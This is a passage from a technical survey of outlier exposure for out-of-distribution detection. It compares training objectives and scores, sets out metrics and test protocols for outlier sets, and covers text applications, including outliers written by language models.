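| Gaussian noise | 10.2% | 14.1% | 0.1% |

An AUROC of about 5% means the network nearly always gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a higher reject probability than an unfamiliar scene. It had probably learned to recognise house numbers, which the scenes resembled even less than the CIFAR-10 photographs did. Lee and colleagues similarly blame overfitting to the outlier set. The confidence loss did better, but still badly.

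The reject class may have done worse because the outliers covered the boundary of the ID data poorly, since house numbers are a narrow outlier set for CIFAR-10. Vernekar and colleagues also suggest poor coverage, but they attribute it to generated outliers, which can't be right because this comparison used real images of house numbers.

Coverage is a less convincing explanation for the second negative result, because Hendrycks and colleagues used broad outlier sets. They report that classifiers with a reject option were "not as competitive" as ordinary classifiers trained with OE, but give no figures. The gap may have been small, since they say the same of multilabel classifiers, which score each class separately and averaged 97.1% AUROC on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.8% for the ordinary classifier.

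Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained an extra reject class, which they call an "abstention" class, on a large, uncurated outlier set, and report that it often beat more complex methods by significant margins on both images and text. The reject class therefore doesn't seem inherently worse on images.

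### What each objective estimates

Bitterwolf and colleagues explain much of this disagreement by distinguishing between what a network learns and how the detector turns that into a score. Their explanation uses $p(i \mid x)$, the probability that $x$ came from the ID data rather than the outlier set, and $p(y \mid x, i)$, the probability of class $y$ if $x$ is ID.

A binary discriminator between ID data and outliers estimates $p(i \mid x)$ directly. An ideal network with a reject class gives that class a probability of $1 - p(i \mid x)$ and gives each ordinary class $p(i \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, i)$. With the confidence loss, the ideal output is a weighted average of the correct class probabilities and a uniform distribution:

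$$p(i \mid x)\,p(y \mid x,i) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(i \mid x)\big)$$

The earlier formula for a contaminated outlier set is a special case of this. These outputs lead to three scores, each of which is higher for inputs that look more ID:

$$s_1 = p(i \mid x)$$

$$s_2 = p(i \mid x)\,\max_y p(y \mid x,i)$$

$$s_3 = p(i \mid x)\Big[\max_y p(y \mid x,i) - \frac{1}{K}\Big] + \frac{1}{K}$$

A binary discriminator gives $s_1$. A classifier with a reject class can give any of the three, depending on how the builder combines its outputs. The top class probability after training with the confidence loss is $s_3$.

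For example, a ten-class network might receive two inputs. The first is 90% likely to be ID, and if it is, its two most likely classes have a probability of 50% each. The second is 50% likely to be ID, and if it is, its most likely class has a probability of 95%. The first has the higher $s_1$ (0.90 versus 0.50), while the second has the higher $s_2$ (0.475 versus 0.45) and the higher $s_3$ (0.525 versus 0.46).

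If the outliers met in deployment come from the same distribution as the training outliers, $s_1$ is the best possible score. Otherwise, $p(i \mid x)$ may be misleading, and the classifier's uncertainty, which $s_3$ also uses, provides a second source of evidence. But $s_3$ can also fail. With two classes, an ID input that is equally likely to belong to either class gets an $s_3$ of 0.5, the same score as an input that is certain to be an outlier.

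Lee and colleagues scored the reject class with $s_1$ and the confidence loss with $s_3$, so part of their result may come from the difference in scores rather than in objectives. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that combining $s_1$ with the classifier's confidence helps when SVHN is the outlier set.

Discriminating ID data from uniform noise provably ranks inputs in the same order as the density of the ID data. Training on uniform noise is therefore an indirect way to estimate density, so density estimates share the weaknesses of noise outliers.

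These equivalences hold only for ideal networks with unlimited data, and only where there are training examples. $p(i \mid x)$ is undefined at any $x$ where neither ID data nor outliers occur. The analysis therefore doesn't contradict the two-dimensional experiment, where the objectives differed at points far from any training example.

### Energy margins

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) train on the energy $E(x)$ instead of the class probabilities. VOS uses the same score, which is low when the logits are high. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, because adding the same number to each of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the paper's example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number have top probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

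Their outlier term sets a limit for each kind of data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{in}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{in})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{out}\big[\max(0,\, m_{out} - E(x'))^2\big]$$

With $m_{in} = -23$ and $m_{out} = -5$, an ID image with an energy of −20 is 3 above $m_{in}$ and adds $3^2 = 9$ to the loss. An outlier at −8 is 3 below $m_{out}$ and also adds 9, while an outlier at −2 adds nothing. The paper swaps the candidate values for the two margins, since ID data should have the lower energy.

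Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal energy ranks inputs in the same order as $s_1$. With these margins, this energy falls linearly from −5 when $p(i \mid x) = 0$ to −23 when $p(i \mid x) = 1$.

Far from the data, the energy of a ReLU network is roughly the negative of its largest logit. If any logit rises along a ray, the energy falls and distant inputs look increasingly ID, whereas the detector keeps rejecting them if all the logits fall, because the energy then rises. Needing all the logits to fall is less fragile than needing their slopes to be exactly equal, as the confidence loss does. But the margins don't enforce this condition, because an outlier stops affecting training once its energy passes its margin.

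### The objectives compared under the same conditions

In 2022, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture and outlier set, OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. The table gives FPR95 with in-distribution inputs as the positive class. The "shared discriminator" is a binary discriminator that shares the classifier's representation. The averages cover seven sets of test outliers for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100.

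| Objective and score | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, top class probability | 53.0% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 80.6% |
| Confidence loss, $s_3$ | 15.2% | 54.1% | 35.0% | 84.6% |
| Reject class, $s_1$ | 18.8% | 72.0% | 31.1% | 93.9% |
| Reject class, $s_2$ | 16.5% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 84.5% |
| Energy margins | 18.6% | 65.6% | 35.9% | 92.8% |
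| Shared discriminator, $s_1$ | 19.6% | 77.5% | 31.9% | 95.3% |
| Shared discriminator, $s_2$ | 16.0% | 58.8% | 33.0% | 82.7% |

The objectives differ little in average performance. Across five combinations of ID data and outlier set, the confidence loss, the reject class and the shared discriminator had mean FPR95 values between 18.4% and 19.6%, whichever score they used.

The choice of score matters more for new classes that resemble the ID classes. On those classes, the methods that rely on $s_1$ did worse than a network trained without outliers, while $s_2$ avoided most of this drop in performance. But $s_1$ did better on house numbers, where the CIFAR-100 network with a reject class had an FPR95 of 11.6% with $s_1$ and 37.1% with $s_2$.

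Liu and colleagues reported a clear advantage for energy margins on CIFAR-10, with an FPR95 of 3.3% compared with 8.5% for OE. The comparison above doesn't show this advantage, but it used different outliers and test sets. It also trained the energy network with outliers only during a final ten epochs of fine-tuning, which may have put that network at a disadvantage.

Sharing a representation helped more than the choice of objective. With $s_3$, average FPR95 was 21.4% on CIFAR-10 and 41.9% on CIFAR-100 when the classifier and discriminator were trained as separate networks, compared with 16.1% and 33.1% when they shared all but the last layer. A shared discriminator can also learn from ID examples without class labels, and it worked better than OE when only a tenth of the ID examples had labels.

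### Targets for Prior Networks

None of these scores fully separates inputs that fall between two familiar classes from unfamiliar inputs. Prior Networks are designed to separate them, but their success depends on how the loss compares the predicted Dirichlet distribution with its target. Malinin and Gales show that the forward KL divergence, which they used originally, fails on ambiguous inputs, and they replace it with the reverse KL divergence.

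Suppose there are three classes, and half of the training images of a certain kind are labeled "cat" and half are labeled "dog". The target parameters are (101, 1, 1) for cats and (1, 101, 1) for dogs. The ideal output for these images would be a narrow distribution around 50% cat and 50% dog.

- **Forward KL** measures the divergence from the target to the prediction. Averaged over the two labels, the target has one peak at "certainly a cat" and another at "certainly a dog". The network can output only a single Dirichlet, and forward KL penalises it heavily for missing either peak, so it spreads out to cover both.
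- **Reverse KL** measures the divergence from the prediction to the target. Averaging over the two labels then amounts to averaging their parameters, which gives a single target of (51, 51, 1).

The next table shows the best possible prediction in each case. Mutual information is the outlier score.

| Input | Loss | Best parameters | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous ID image | Forward KL | (0.28, 0.28, 0.17) | 0.62 |
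| Ambiguous ID image | Reverse KL | (51, 51, 1) | 0.01 |
| OOD image | Either | (1, 1, 1) | 0.27 |

With forward KL, the ambiguous ID image therefore looks more like an outlier than a real outlier does. Malinin and Gales observed this in a test with three overlapping classes and outliers in a thin shell around the data. With forward KL, mutual information was higher along the class boundaries than outside the data. With reverse KL, it was low inside the data and high outside.

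Forward KL also hurt classification. On CIFAR-10 the error rate was 14.7%, compared with 7.5% for reverse KL and 8.0% for an ordinary network.

Reverse KL doesn't solve the extrapolation problem. The Dirichlet parameters are exponentials of the logits, so the flat target for outliers requires every logit to be exactly zero. If one logit rises along a ray, the network becomes confident again.

### Matching the objective to the outlier set

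When all the outliers lie close to the ID data, a reject class is the best starting point, because its lead over the ID classes can keep growing beyond the outliers. Adding distant outliers is a sensible precaution, and the confidence loss can also work if there are enough of them. But filling the space with outliers is practical only when it has few dimensions.

With a broad and varied outlier set, the confidence loss, a reject class and a shared discriminator perform about equally well, so the builder can choose whichever is easiest to add to the existing classifier. The choice of score needs more care. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend $s_2$, with a reject class or a shared discriminator, as the safest choice when the outliers in deployment are unknown. Using $s_1$ or energy margins is reasonable when those outliers will probably resemble the training outliers, but not when the main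 concern is new classes similar to the ID ones.

A Prior Network trained with reverse KL is worth considering when ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs need different treatment, for instance if a doctor should review ambiguous scans and a technician should check the scanner after unfamiliar ones. If inputs have no natural limits, using a model proven to have low confidence far from the data is safer than relying on any of these losses to extrapolate well.

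## Testing whether an outlier set surrounds the data

No training objective guarantees that a detector's boundary will close on a side of the data where the training set has no outliers, so the builder needs to check for such sides. One way is to measure where the outliers lie before training on them. The other is to train a detector and test it on kinds of outliers that were not in its training set.

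### Three metrics for an outlier set

Abbasi and colleagues define the best outlier set as one that, when used to train a classifier with a reject class, leads to few errors on new ID data and on other kinds of outlier. Applying this definition directly would mean training a separate classifier for every candidate set, so they propose three metrics that need only one ordinary classifier, trained on the ID data alone.

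Softmax-based entropy measures how evenly that classifier spreads the outliers over the ID classes. If $p_c$ is the share of outliers that it assigns to class $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \log p_c$$

Suppose there are four classes, and the classifier assigns 70% of the outliers to one class and 10% to each of the others. The entropy is then $0.25 + 3 \times 0.23 = 0.94$ nats. An even split would give the maximum, $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ nats. Low entropy suggests that some classes have few outliers near them, but high entropy doesn't show that the outliers surround the data, because they could still bunch together at one spot beside each class.

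The coverage ratio looks for such bunching in the penultimate layer. For each outlier with representation $z'_j$, let $N_k(z'_j)$ be the $k$ ID examples with the nearest representations. With $N$ ID examples and $M$ outliers, the coverage ratio is the share of ID examples that are a near neighbour of at least one outlier:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\left|\,\bigcup_{j=1}^{M} N_k(z'_j)\right|$$

The coverage distance is the average distance between the outliers and these neighbours:

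$$D = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\;\sum_{z \in N_k(z'_j)} \|z - z'_j\|$$

For example, suppose the representations are single numbers, with ID examples at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and outliers at 5.5, 6 and 7. With $k=2$, all three outliers have the same neighbours, 4 and 5, so the coverage ratio is 40% and the coverage distance is 1.67. Moving the outlier at 7 to 0 adds 1 and 2 as neighbours. The ratio rises to 80% and the distance falls to 1.33.

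Abbasi and colleagues look for a set with high entropy and a high coverage ratio, and treat distance as secondary. They used $k=4$ and compared equal numbers of outliers from each set. The sets ranked the same with other values of $k$.

### How well the metrics predicted detection

The metrics were tested on two image datasets, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and on Urban-Sound, which has ten classes of city noise. CIFAR-100, with the classes that overlap with CIFAR-10 removed, ranked as the most protective outlier set for both image datasets. The least protective real sets were iSUN for SVHN and SVHN for CIFAR-10. For Urban-Sound, a collection of environmental sounds ranked best, while spoken commands and recordings of acoustic scenes did poorly.

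Gaussian noise shows why the metrics should be used together. For SVHN, it had a high coverage ratio but very low entropy, because the classifier assigned most of the noise to a few classes. The detectors trained on noise had the lowest average rejection rates.

The next table gives results for networks trained with the confidence loss. ID is the positive class for FPR95, and the averages leave out the outlier set used in training.

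| ID data | Outliers in training | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (rated least protective) | 86.4% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | iSUN | 86.2% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.3% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 93.9% | 34.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (rated most protective) | 93.0% | 26.1% |
| Urban-Sound | Spoken commands (rated low) | 59.2% | 63.1% |
| Urban-Sound | Acoustic scenes (rated low) | 45.4% | 85.1% |
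| Urban-Sound | Environmental sounds (rated most protective) | 71.4% | 60.7% |

The top-rated sets gave the lowest FPR95 in all three tasks. For SVHN, FPR95 fell from 32.0% with iSUN to 0.07% with CIFAR-100. But the ratings didn't predict every result. On CIFAR-10, iSUN did slightly worse than the set rated least protective, and TinyImageNet had the highest AUROC. On Urban-Sound, FPR95 was only 2.4 points lower with the top-rated set than with spoken commands.

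The rows also use different tests, because no network was tested on the outliers it was trained on. The CIFAR-10 network trained with CIFAR-100 outliers therefore avoided CIFAR-100, probably the hardest of the five tests. CIFAR-100 is also both varied and similar to CIFAR-10, and either property, rather than coverage, could explain its success as an outlier set.

Abbasi and colleagues also trained networks with a reject class. For CIFAR-10, the average rejection rate was 85.1% with CIFAR-100 as the outlier set and 21.4% with SVHN. These averages appear to include test outliers from the same source as the training outliers. With five or six test sets, a detector that rejected every outlier from its training source and no others would average 17–20%, so the SVHN-trained detector had learned to reject almost nothing besides SVHN.

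The networks also rejected some ID inputs. The network trained on CIFAR-100 rejected 5.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, and the best Urban-Sound network rejected 12.0% of its ID sounds. An ordinary classifier would have misclassified some of these inputs. The share of CIFAR-10 images assigned a wrong class fell from 12.0% to 9.0%.

### Full coverage on one side only

An outlier set can have perfect coverage and still leave a whole side of the data empty. Suppose each representation consists of two numbers, a horizontal position and a height. Ten ID examples lie on a line at height 0, at positions 1 to 10. The first five belong to class A and the rest to class B. The outlier set has one outlier at height 1 directly above each ID example, and the classifier assigns each outlier to the class of the example below it. With $k=1$:

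- The classifier assigns five outliers to each class, so the entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for two classes.
- Each outlier's nearest neighbour is the example below it, so the coverage ratio is 100%.
- Every outlier is 1 unit from its neighbour, so the coverage distance is 1.

But no outliers lie below the line or beyond its ends. A detector that rejects only inputs above height 0.5 makes no training errors, even though it accepts inputs at heights of −1 and −1,000.

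Moving every second outlier to height −1 would put outliers on both sides of the line, but none of the three scores would change. A larger $k$ wouldn't help, because moving an outlier from height 1 to height −1 doesn't change its distance to any ID example.

The problem gets worse with more dimensions. If the ID representations vary along only 10 of 128 directions, an outlier can rotate within the other 118 without changing its distance to any ID example. So coverage ratio and distance are the same whether the outliers spread over all 118 directions or cluster in one.

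An outlier set can also score well on these metrics by overlapping the ID data. A fresh sample of ID examples would have a high coverage ratio, a very small coverage distance and, if the classes were balanced, high entropy, but training on it as outliers would be harmful. The builder therefore has to remove ID examples before computing the scores, and should be suspicious if the outliers are as close to the ID examples as those examples are to one another.

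A low score is still a useful warning. If the classifier assigns almost no outliers to a class, or most ID examples are never a near neighbour of an outlier, the outlier set may have a gap near that class or those examples.

### Checking for missing sides

Vernekar and colleagues use directions perpendicular to the data manifold to place new outliers, not to score an existing set. A measure from software testing comes closer to what the builder needs. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, record the highest and lowest output of each neuron on the training data, then check whether a set of test inputs goes beyond these limits. Of $n$ neurons, suppose that the test inputs push $U$ above their highest training output and $L$ below their lowest. The *neuron boundary coverage* is

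$$\frac{U+L}{2n}$$

In the example with ten points, the two numbers in the representation can be treated as two neurons. Some outliers are above the training range for height, but none are below it, and all are within the range for position. They reach one of four regions, so the score is 25%. Adding one outlier below the line and one beyond each end would raise the score to 100%.

This measure detects the missing side, but it is easy to satisfy. Just two outliers, at (11, 1) and (0, −1), would reach all four regions. Even for representations of 512 numbers, two outliers could in principle be enough, at any distance from the data.

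Ma and colleagues designed the measure to judge how thoroughly a set of inputs tests a network, and did not apply it to outlier sets. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, a sample of 5,000 ImageNet test images reached 4.1% of the regions. Adding adversarial images from an iterative attack raised this to 11.5%. However, higher coverage may not mean much for the network's behaviour. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the result in its title for criteria of this kind.

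A builder could adapt the idea by replacing single neurons with the directions along which each class varies, from most to least, and requiring several outliers just beyond the data at both ends of each direction. If each representation has 512 numbers, that makes 1,024 ends per class. This check, which none of these papers tests, would expose the one-sided set but could still miss gaps that lie diagonally between the directions.

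### Separate outliers for tuning and testing

Since the measurements are incomplete, the builder also has to test the trained detector. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, propose a procedure called OD-test, whose central rule is that the outliers used for tuning must come from a different dataset than the outliers used for testing:

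1. Train the method on the ID dataset.
2. Use a second dataset as outliers to choose the threshold and any other settings.
3. Measure accuracy on new ID examples and on outliers from a third dataset.
4. Repeat with every suitable combination of datasets and average the results.

Each test gives ID data and outliers equal weight, so guessing has an accuracy of 50%.

To show why the third dataset matters, Shafaei and colleagues trained a binary classifier to separate an ID dataset from a single outlier dataset. The classifier was nearly perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its accuracy averaged 68% over 308 combinations when the outliers came from a third dataset. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images would have 68% accuracy if it detected 41% of the outliers.

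Methods that could adapt more to the tuning outliers tended to lose the most accuracy. ODIN, which adjusts only a few settings, was the best method on larger images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

Shafaei and colleagues assume that learning a reliable "none" class isn't viable in practice. Their experiment doesn't settle whether that is true, because they gave the binary classifier outliers from only one dataset at a time and did not test OE with a broad collection. They recommend using the widest available variety of outliers.

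For a detector trained on outliers, the rule means the training, validation and test outliers should come from three different datasets. The CIFAR-10 detector that caught nearly all house numbers but only about a tenth of the unfamiliar scenes would have failed this test.

### Holding out whole sources

The builder should hold out entire sources for the test group. Splitting one outlier collection at random doesn't produce a separate test group, because both halves share the same cameras, image sizes and subjects.

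*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* holds out a whole type of shift from training. Near outliers come from the same kind of signal as the ID data, such as another set of heart recordings, and far outliers come from other kinds. Detectors trained on far outliers are tested on near ones, and vice versa. On multichannel data, training on far outliers lowered FPR95 (with ID as the positive class) for near ones from 6.05% to 4.94%, but training on near outliers raised it for far ones from 3.30% to 4.21%.

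The second result gives some reason to doubt that a model trained to reject close outliers will also reject more distant ones. But the near outliers were also fewer and less varied, so their closeness may not be the cause of this result. Mixing the outliers with ID data to add variety reduced FPR95 to 3.03%.

With only a few outlier sources, the builder can leave out each one in turn, train on the rest and test on the one left out. The worst result matters as much as the average. Catching all the outliers from four held-out sources and 10% from the fifth gives an average of 82%, even though most outliers on one side of the data are missed. Abbasi and colleagues also start from the worst case. They first define an outlier set's quality by its largest error gap over all outlier distributions, then replace the largest gap with a sum.

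Training and test outliers from different sources can still resemble each other, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of OE's success on small datasets to this overlap. A builder can check for it as they did, by comparing how strongly the two groups activate the network's last block, and give less weight to a good result if the groups overlap.

The choice of measure can also change which detector ranks higher. Shen and colleagues trained two detectors on 100 ImageNet classes, with 800 other classes as outliers. Their method had a better FPR95 than ordinary OE (63.6% versus 69.2%) but a worse AUROC (80.8% versus 85.8%). The builder should decide which kind of error matters before running the test.

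### Searching for outliers that the detector misses

A fixed test set contains only the outliers that someone happened to collect. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022), Yoon, Choi and colleagues instead search for the outliers that a detector is worst at detecting. They use a generator $g$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an outlier, and look for the $z$ that gives the lowest outlier score $f(g(z))$.

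They used three kinds of generator. One rotates, shifts, scales or shears an existing outlier, another changes its colours, and the third is a GAN trained on the test outliers, with 64 numbers as input. The search needs only the detector's score, not its gradients. It favours low scores by sampling from

$$p(z) \propto e^{-f(g(z))/T}$$

At each step, the search makes a small random change to $z$. It always keeps a change that lowers the score, and sometimes keeps one that raises it, so it can escape from a region that contains no worse failure. The temperature $T$ sets how often it keeps changes that raise the score. After 2,000 steps, it returns the outlier with the lowest score it has found.

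The table gives AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers. The last four columns use the worst versions found, including by a search over barely visible pixel changes. CSI is a self-supervised detector that trains without an outlier dataset.

| Detector | Real house numbers | Small pixel changes | Rotation, shift, scale, shear | Colour | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 99.7% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
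| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |

The three detectors perform almost equally well on the ordinary test but differ under the searches. ATOM, which trains on adversarially altered outliers, withstood small pixel changes but not the GAN. CSI did much better than the others on generated house numbers, but on generated faces its AUROC was 48.4%, compared with 73.6% for OE and 77.1% for ATOM. Resistance to one kind of search therefore did not reliably predict resistance to another.

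These figures describe worst cases. To reject the most convincing generated house number, the OE detector would also have to reject about 82% of CIFAR-10 test images. Rejecting the most convincing real house number in the test set would already mean rejecting 44% of them.

The search is also limited to what its generator can produce. A GAN trained on house numbers can explore variations of house numbers thoroughly, but searching with it won't reveal that the detector accepts X-rays. Testing on held-out sources covers many kinds of outlier but each less thoroughly, so the two tests complement each other.

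A missed outlier doesn't always mean that the outlier set has a gap. The builder can check its representation:

- If it lies among the ID data, the cause is feature collapse, and the encoder has to change.
- If it lies outside the ID data and far from every training outlier, the outlier set probably has a gap there.
- If it lies beside training outliers that the detector rejects, more outliers of the same kind may tighten the boundary, or the objective may need more weight.

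Adding the outliers the detector missed to the training set can close the gaps they reveal. The next test then needs a different generator or source, because the detector has now trained on outliers from this one.

### What a passed test shows

If a detector catches all 300 outliers in a random sample from one source, the builder can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of outliers from that source. This bound doesn't apply to any other source.

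For new kinds of outlier, the number of sources matters more than the number of examples. If a detector passes on five held-out sources, and future sources are like random draws from the same population, it could still fail on as many as 45% of them at the same level of confidence. Lowering that bound below 10% would take 29 sources without a failure. Even these estimates are optimistic, because the available datasets are those that researchers found convenient to collect, not a random sample of what a deployed system will receive. Passing any finite number of tests cannot rule out the worst case in the learnability theorems, where the outliers occupy a gap that nobody sampled.

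A detector can pass these tests even if the outlier set doesn't surround the data. The network may have generalised to reject inputs on a side where the set has no outliers, but it could accept them after being retrained from a different random start. The builder should therefore repeat the tests on every new version of the detector.

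## Text, graphs, tables, sensor data and regression

Most of the detectors described so far classify photographs, and the recipes for training them rely on things that photographs happen to provide. Whether a recipe suits another application depends on five questions:

1. Is there a large pool of data that certainly lies outside the training distribution?
2. Does a small change to an input have a predictable meaning?
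3. Is there a generator that produces convincing inputs?
4. What should the model output when it receives an outlier?
5. Who can say what is outside?

| Application | Pool of outside data | Small changes | Generator | Output on an outlier | Who can say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects | Web photographs | The picture looks the same | Image generators | Uniform class probabilities or a reject class | Almost anyone who looks |
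| Text | Encyclopedias, books, reviews | One word can reverse the meaning | Language models | The same as for photographs | Whoever defines the task, since topics and styles overlap |
| Molecules and other graphs | Databases, which may contain ID examples | One bond can make a molecule impossible | Only if it respects the rules of the domain | A class or a number, depending on the task | A specialist, sometimes only after an experiment |
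| Tables | Rare, because other tables have other columns | Depends on the column and its unit | Hard to check by eye | A class or a number | Someone who knows the data |
| Sensor recordings | Other signals, but few recordings of faults | Depends on the sensor | Often none | Class probabilities or a single outlier score | An engineer or a doctor |
| Industrial inspection | Web photographs, which are too distant | A faint scratch can be a defect | Artificial defects | A single outlier score | A quality inspector |
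| Street scenes | Pictures of unusual objects | The picture looks the same | Image generators | A box labelled as unknown | Whoever chooses the objects to recognise |
| Regression | Depends on the inputs | The correct output changes too | Depends on the inputs | A wide range of values | Depends on the inputs |

### Real text as outliers

Of these data types, text is the most like photographs because so much of it is available. Hendrycks and colleagues applied OE to three text classifiers. One sorts posts from online discussion groups into 20 topics (20 Newsgroups), another sorts questions into 50 types (TREC), and the third sorts film reviews into positive and negative (SST). The outliers were individual sentences from Wikipedia. They trained each network without outliers for five epochs, then with the confidence loss for two more.

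| ID data | FPR90 without OE | FPR90 with OE | AUROC without OE | AUROC with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

OOD is the positive class in FPR90, so after OE the TREC detector caught 90% of the outliers while wrongly flagging 0.8% of the ordinary questions. FPR90 is more lenient than FPR95, so these figures aren't comparable with the FPR95 figures for images.

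The choice of outlier text made little difference for the film reviews. The AUROC was 90.1% with books from Project Gutenberg and 89.3% with Wikipedia. But preparing the outliers to resemble the in-distribution text improved detection significantly. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a network may otherwise use easy cues to distinguish the two sets.

This could happen with TREC, whose examples are all questions, while nearly all Wikipedia sentences are statements. A network could separate the two using the question mark alone, and would then accept questions about any unfamiliar subject as in-distribution. This is the same failure as memorising the noise in noisy photographs. Stripping punctuation from both sets would remove that cue, but word order would often still identify a question.

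OE also worked on language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Hendrycks and colleagues trained two on newspaper articles, then used an outlier loss that pushed their predictions on Wikipedia text towards uniform. FPR90 fell from 48.5% to 1.0% for the model that predicts words, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for the model that predicts single characters, even though the researchers had lowercased the Wikipedia text and removed any characters that the newspaper text lacked. One possible reason is that spelling is much the same in all English text, so single characters are of little use in identifying where a passage came from.

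Making outliers by altering the training text is harder than finding other text. Deleting "not" from "not worth watching" reverses the label of a film review, while replacing "film" with "movie" changes almost nothing. A gradient step on word vectors usually produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any word.

In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) generated outliers by compressing an input, adding noise to the compressed version and decoding the result. They used this method on handwritten digits but left it out of their text experiments because applying it to text was "not trivial".

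For a Prior Network trained on film reviews, the outliers were instead Amazon book reviews. It is debatable whether these are out of distribution, since a classifier of film reviews may well recognise a positive book review. Training on book reviews as outliers would teach it to be uncertain about them. This did not harm the study, which was about how uncertainty relates to the classes, but it would matter to someone deploying the classifier.

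### Outliers written by language models

A language model can write outliers to order. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, used Llama 3 70B for this and distinguished two cases:

- **Near outliers** come from the same domain as the ID data but belong to other classes. The prompt includes ID examples as a guide.
- **Far outliers** come from another domain. The language model first writes a few examples of that domain, and these go into a second prompt that asks for more.

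After removing texts that were invalid, repetitive or of unsuitable length, they trained a smaller language model as a classifier with a reject class. One ID dataset consisted of comments from news sites, labelled as toxic or not, and the other of questions and answers about non-violent unethical behaviour, labelled as harmful or not. The table gives FPR95 with ID as the positive class. "Real outliers" means training on examples from the same source as the test outliers, which a builder normally wouldn't have.

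| ID data | Test outliers | Best score without outliers | Written outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | Maths problems | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| News comments | Python problems | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| News comments | Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| News comments | Statements about minorities | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Unethical behaviour | Maths problems | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
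| Unethical behaviour | Python problems | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unethical behaviour | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Unethical behaviour | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

The written outliers were far better than no outliers, but they left a large gap on the last two rows, where the test outliers are other categories of harm from the same dataset. In one of these cases, where the written outliers stood in for sexual content, drugs and weapons, classification accuracy on the ID data also fell from 83.5% to 68.9%. It fell to 73.5% even with real outliers, so these categories are hard to separate from unethical behaviour in general.

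The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. Abbas and colleagues trained a separate detector for each row, with written outliers that stood in for that row's test data. This requires knowing in advance what kind of outliers will arrive, such as maths problems, which is usually unknown in OOD detection. In a more informative experiment, a detector of news comments trained on written stand-ins for the maths problems and the statements about minorities had an FPR95 of 0% on Python problems, which it had not trained on. But Python problems are very unlike news comments, so a loose boundary may have been enough to separate them.

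A missed outlier wasn't always a mistake. The detector accepted 145 of the statements about minorities as in-distribution and correctly labeled 111 of them as toxic or non-toxic. The benchmark counts these statements as outliers because they come from a different dataset, but a toxicity classifier probably should label a toxic statement about a minority rather than decline to judge it.

Abbas and colleagues chose a more useful definition of ID and OOD for a reward model, which scores a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. The reward model they used picks the better answer 98% of the time in ordinary chat but only 58% of the time in maths and coding, so they treated chat as ID and maths and coding as OOD. One extra layer, trained on written outliers, distinguished the two with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% when trained on real outliers. They froze the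 rest of the model, so its scores didn't change.

They also tested whether the detector could help a classifier abstain from answering some inputs. With news comments as the ID data and statements about minorities as outliers, abstaining on a fifth of the inputs removed 60% of the outliers. DICE, a score that needs no outliers in training, removed 34%.

Removing more outliers didn't always lead to fewer errors. In the experiment with sexual content, drugs and weapons, the detector trained with the written outliers removed 44% of the outliers, while declining the inputs with the lowest top class probability removed 27%. Yet the second rule gave a slightly lower overall error. It also declined many ID inputs that the classifier was unsure about, and many of those were probably misclassified. Guérin and colleagues' objection to OOD detection applies here too, since an outlier set trains a model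 to decline unfamiliar inputs but not difficult familiar ones.

*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reverses the usual roles in detecting text written by language models. It treats machine-written text as the ID data, because it is comparatively uniform, and human writing as the outliers. Human writing varies so much by author, style and genre that a limited sample can't represent it. A detector trained with such a sample as its outlier set may classify an unusual author's writing as machine-written, which could lead to a false accusation.

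### Graphs, tables and sensor recordings

A molecule can be represented as a graph in which the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. A bond is either there or not, so the smallest possible change is to add, remove or replace an atom or a bond. Many such changes produce molecules that can't normally exist, such as one containing a carbon atom with five bonds. A network trained on these outliers could learn to count bonds and still accept every real molecule, including those outside the distribution.

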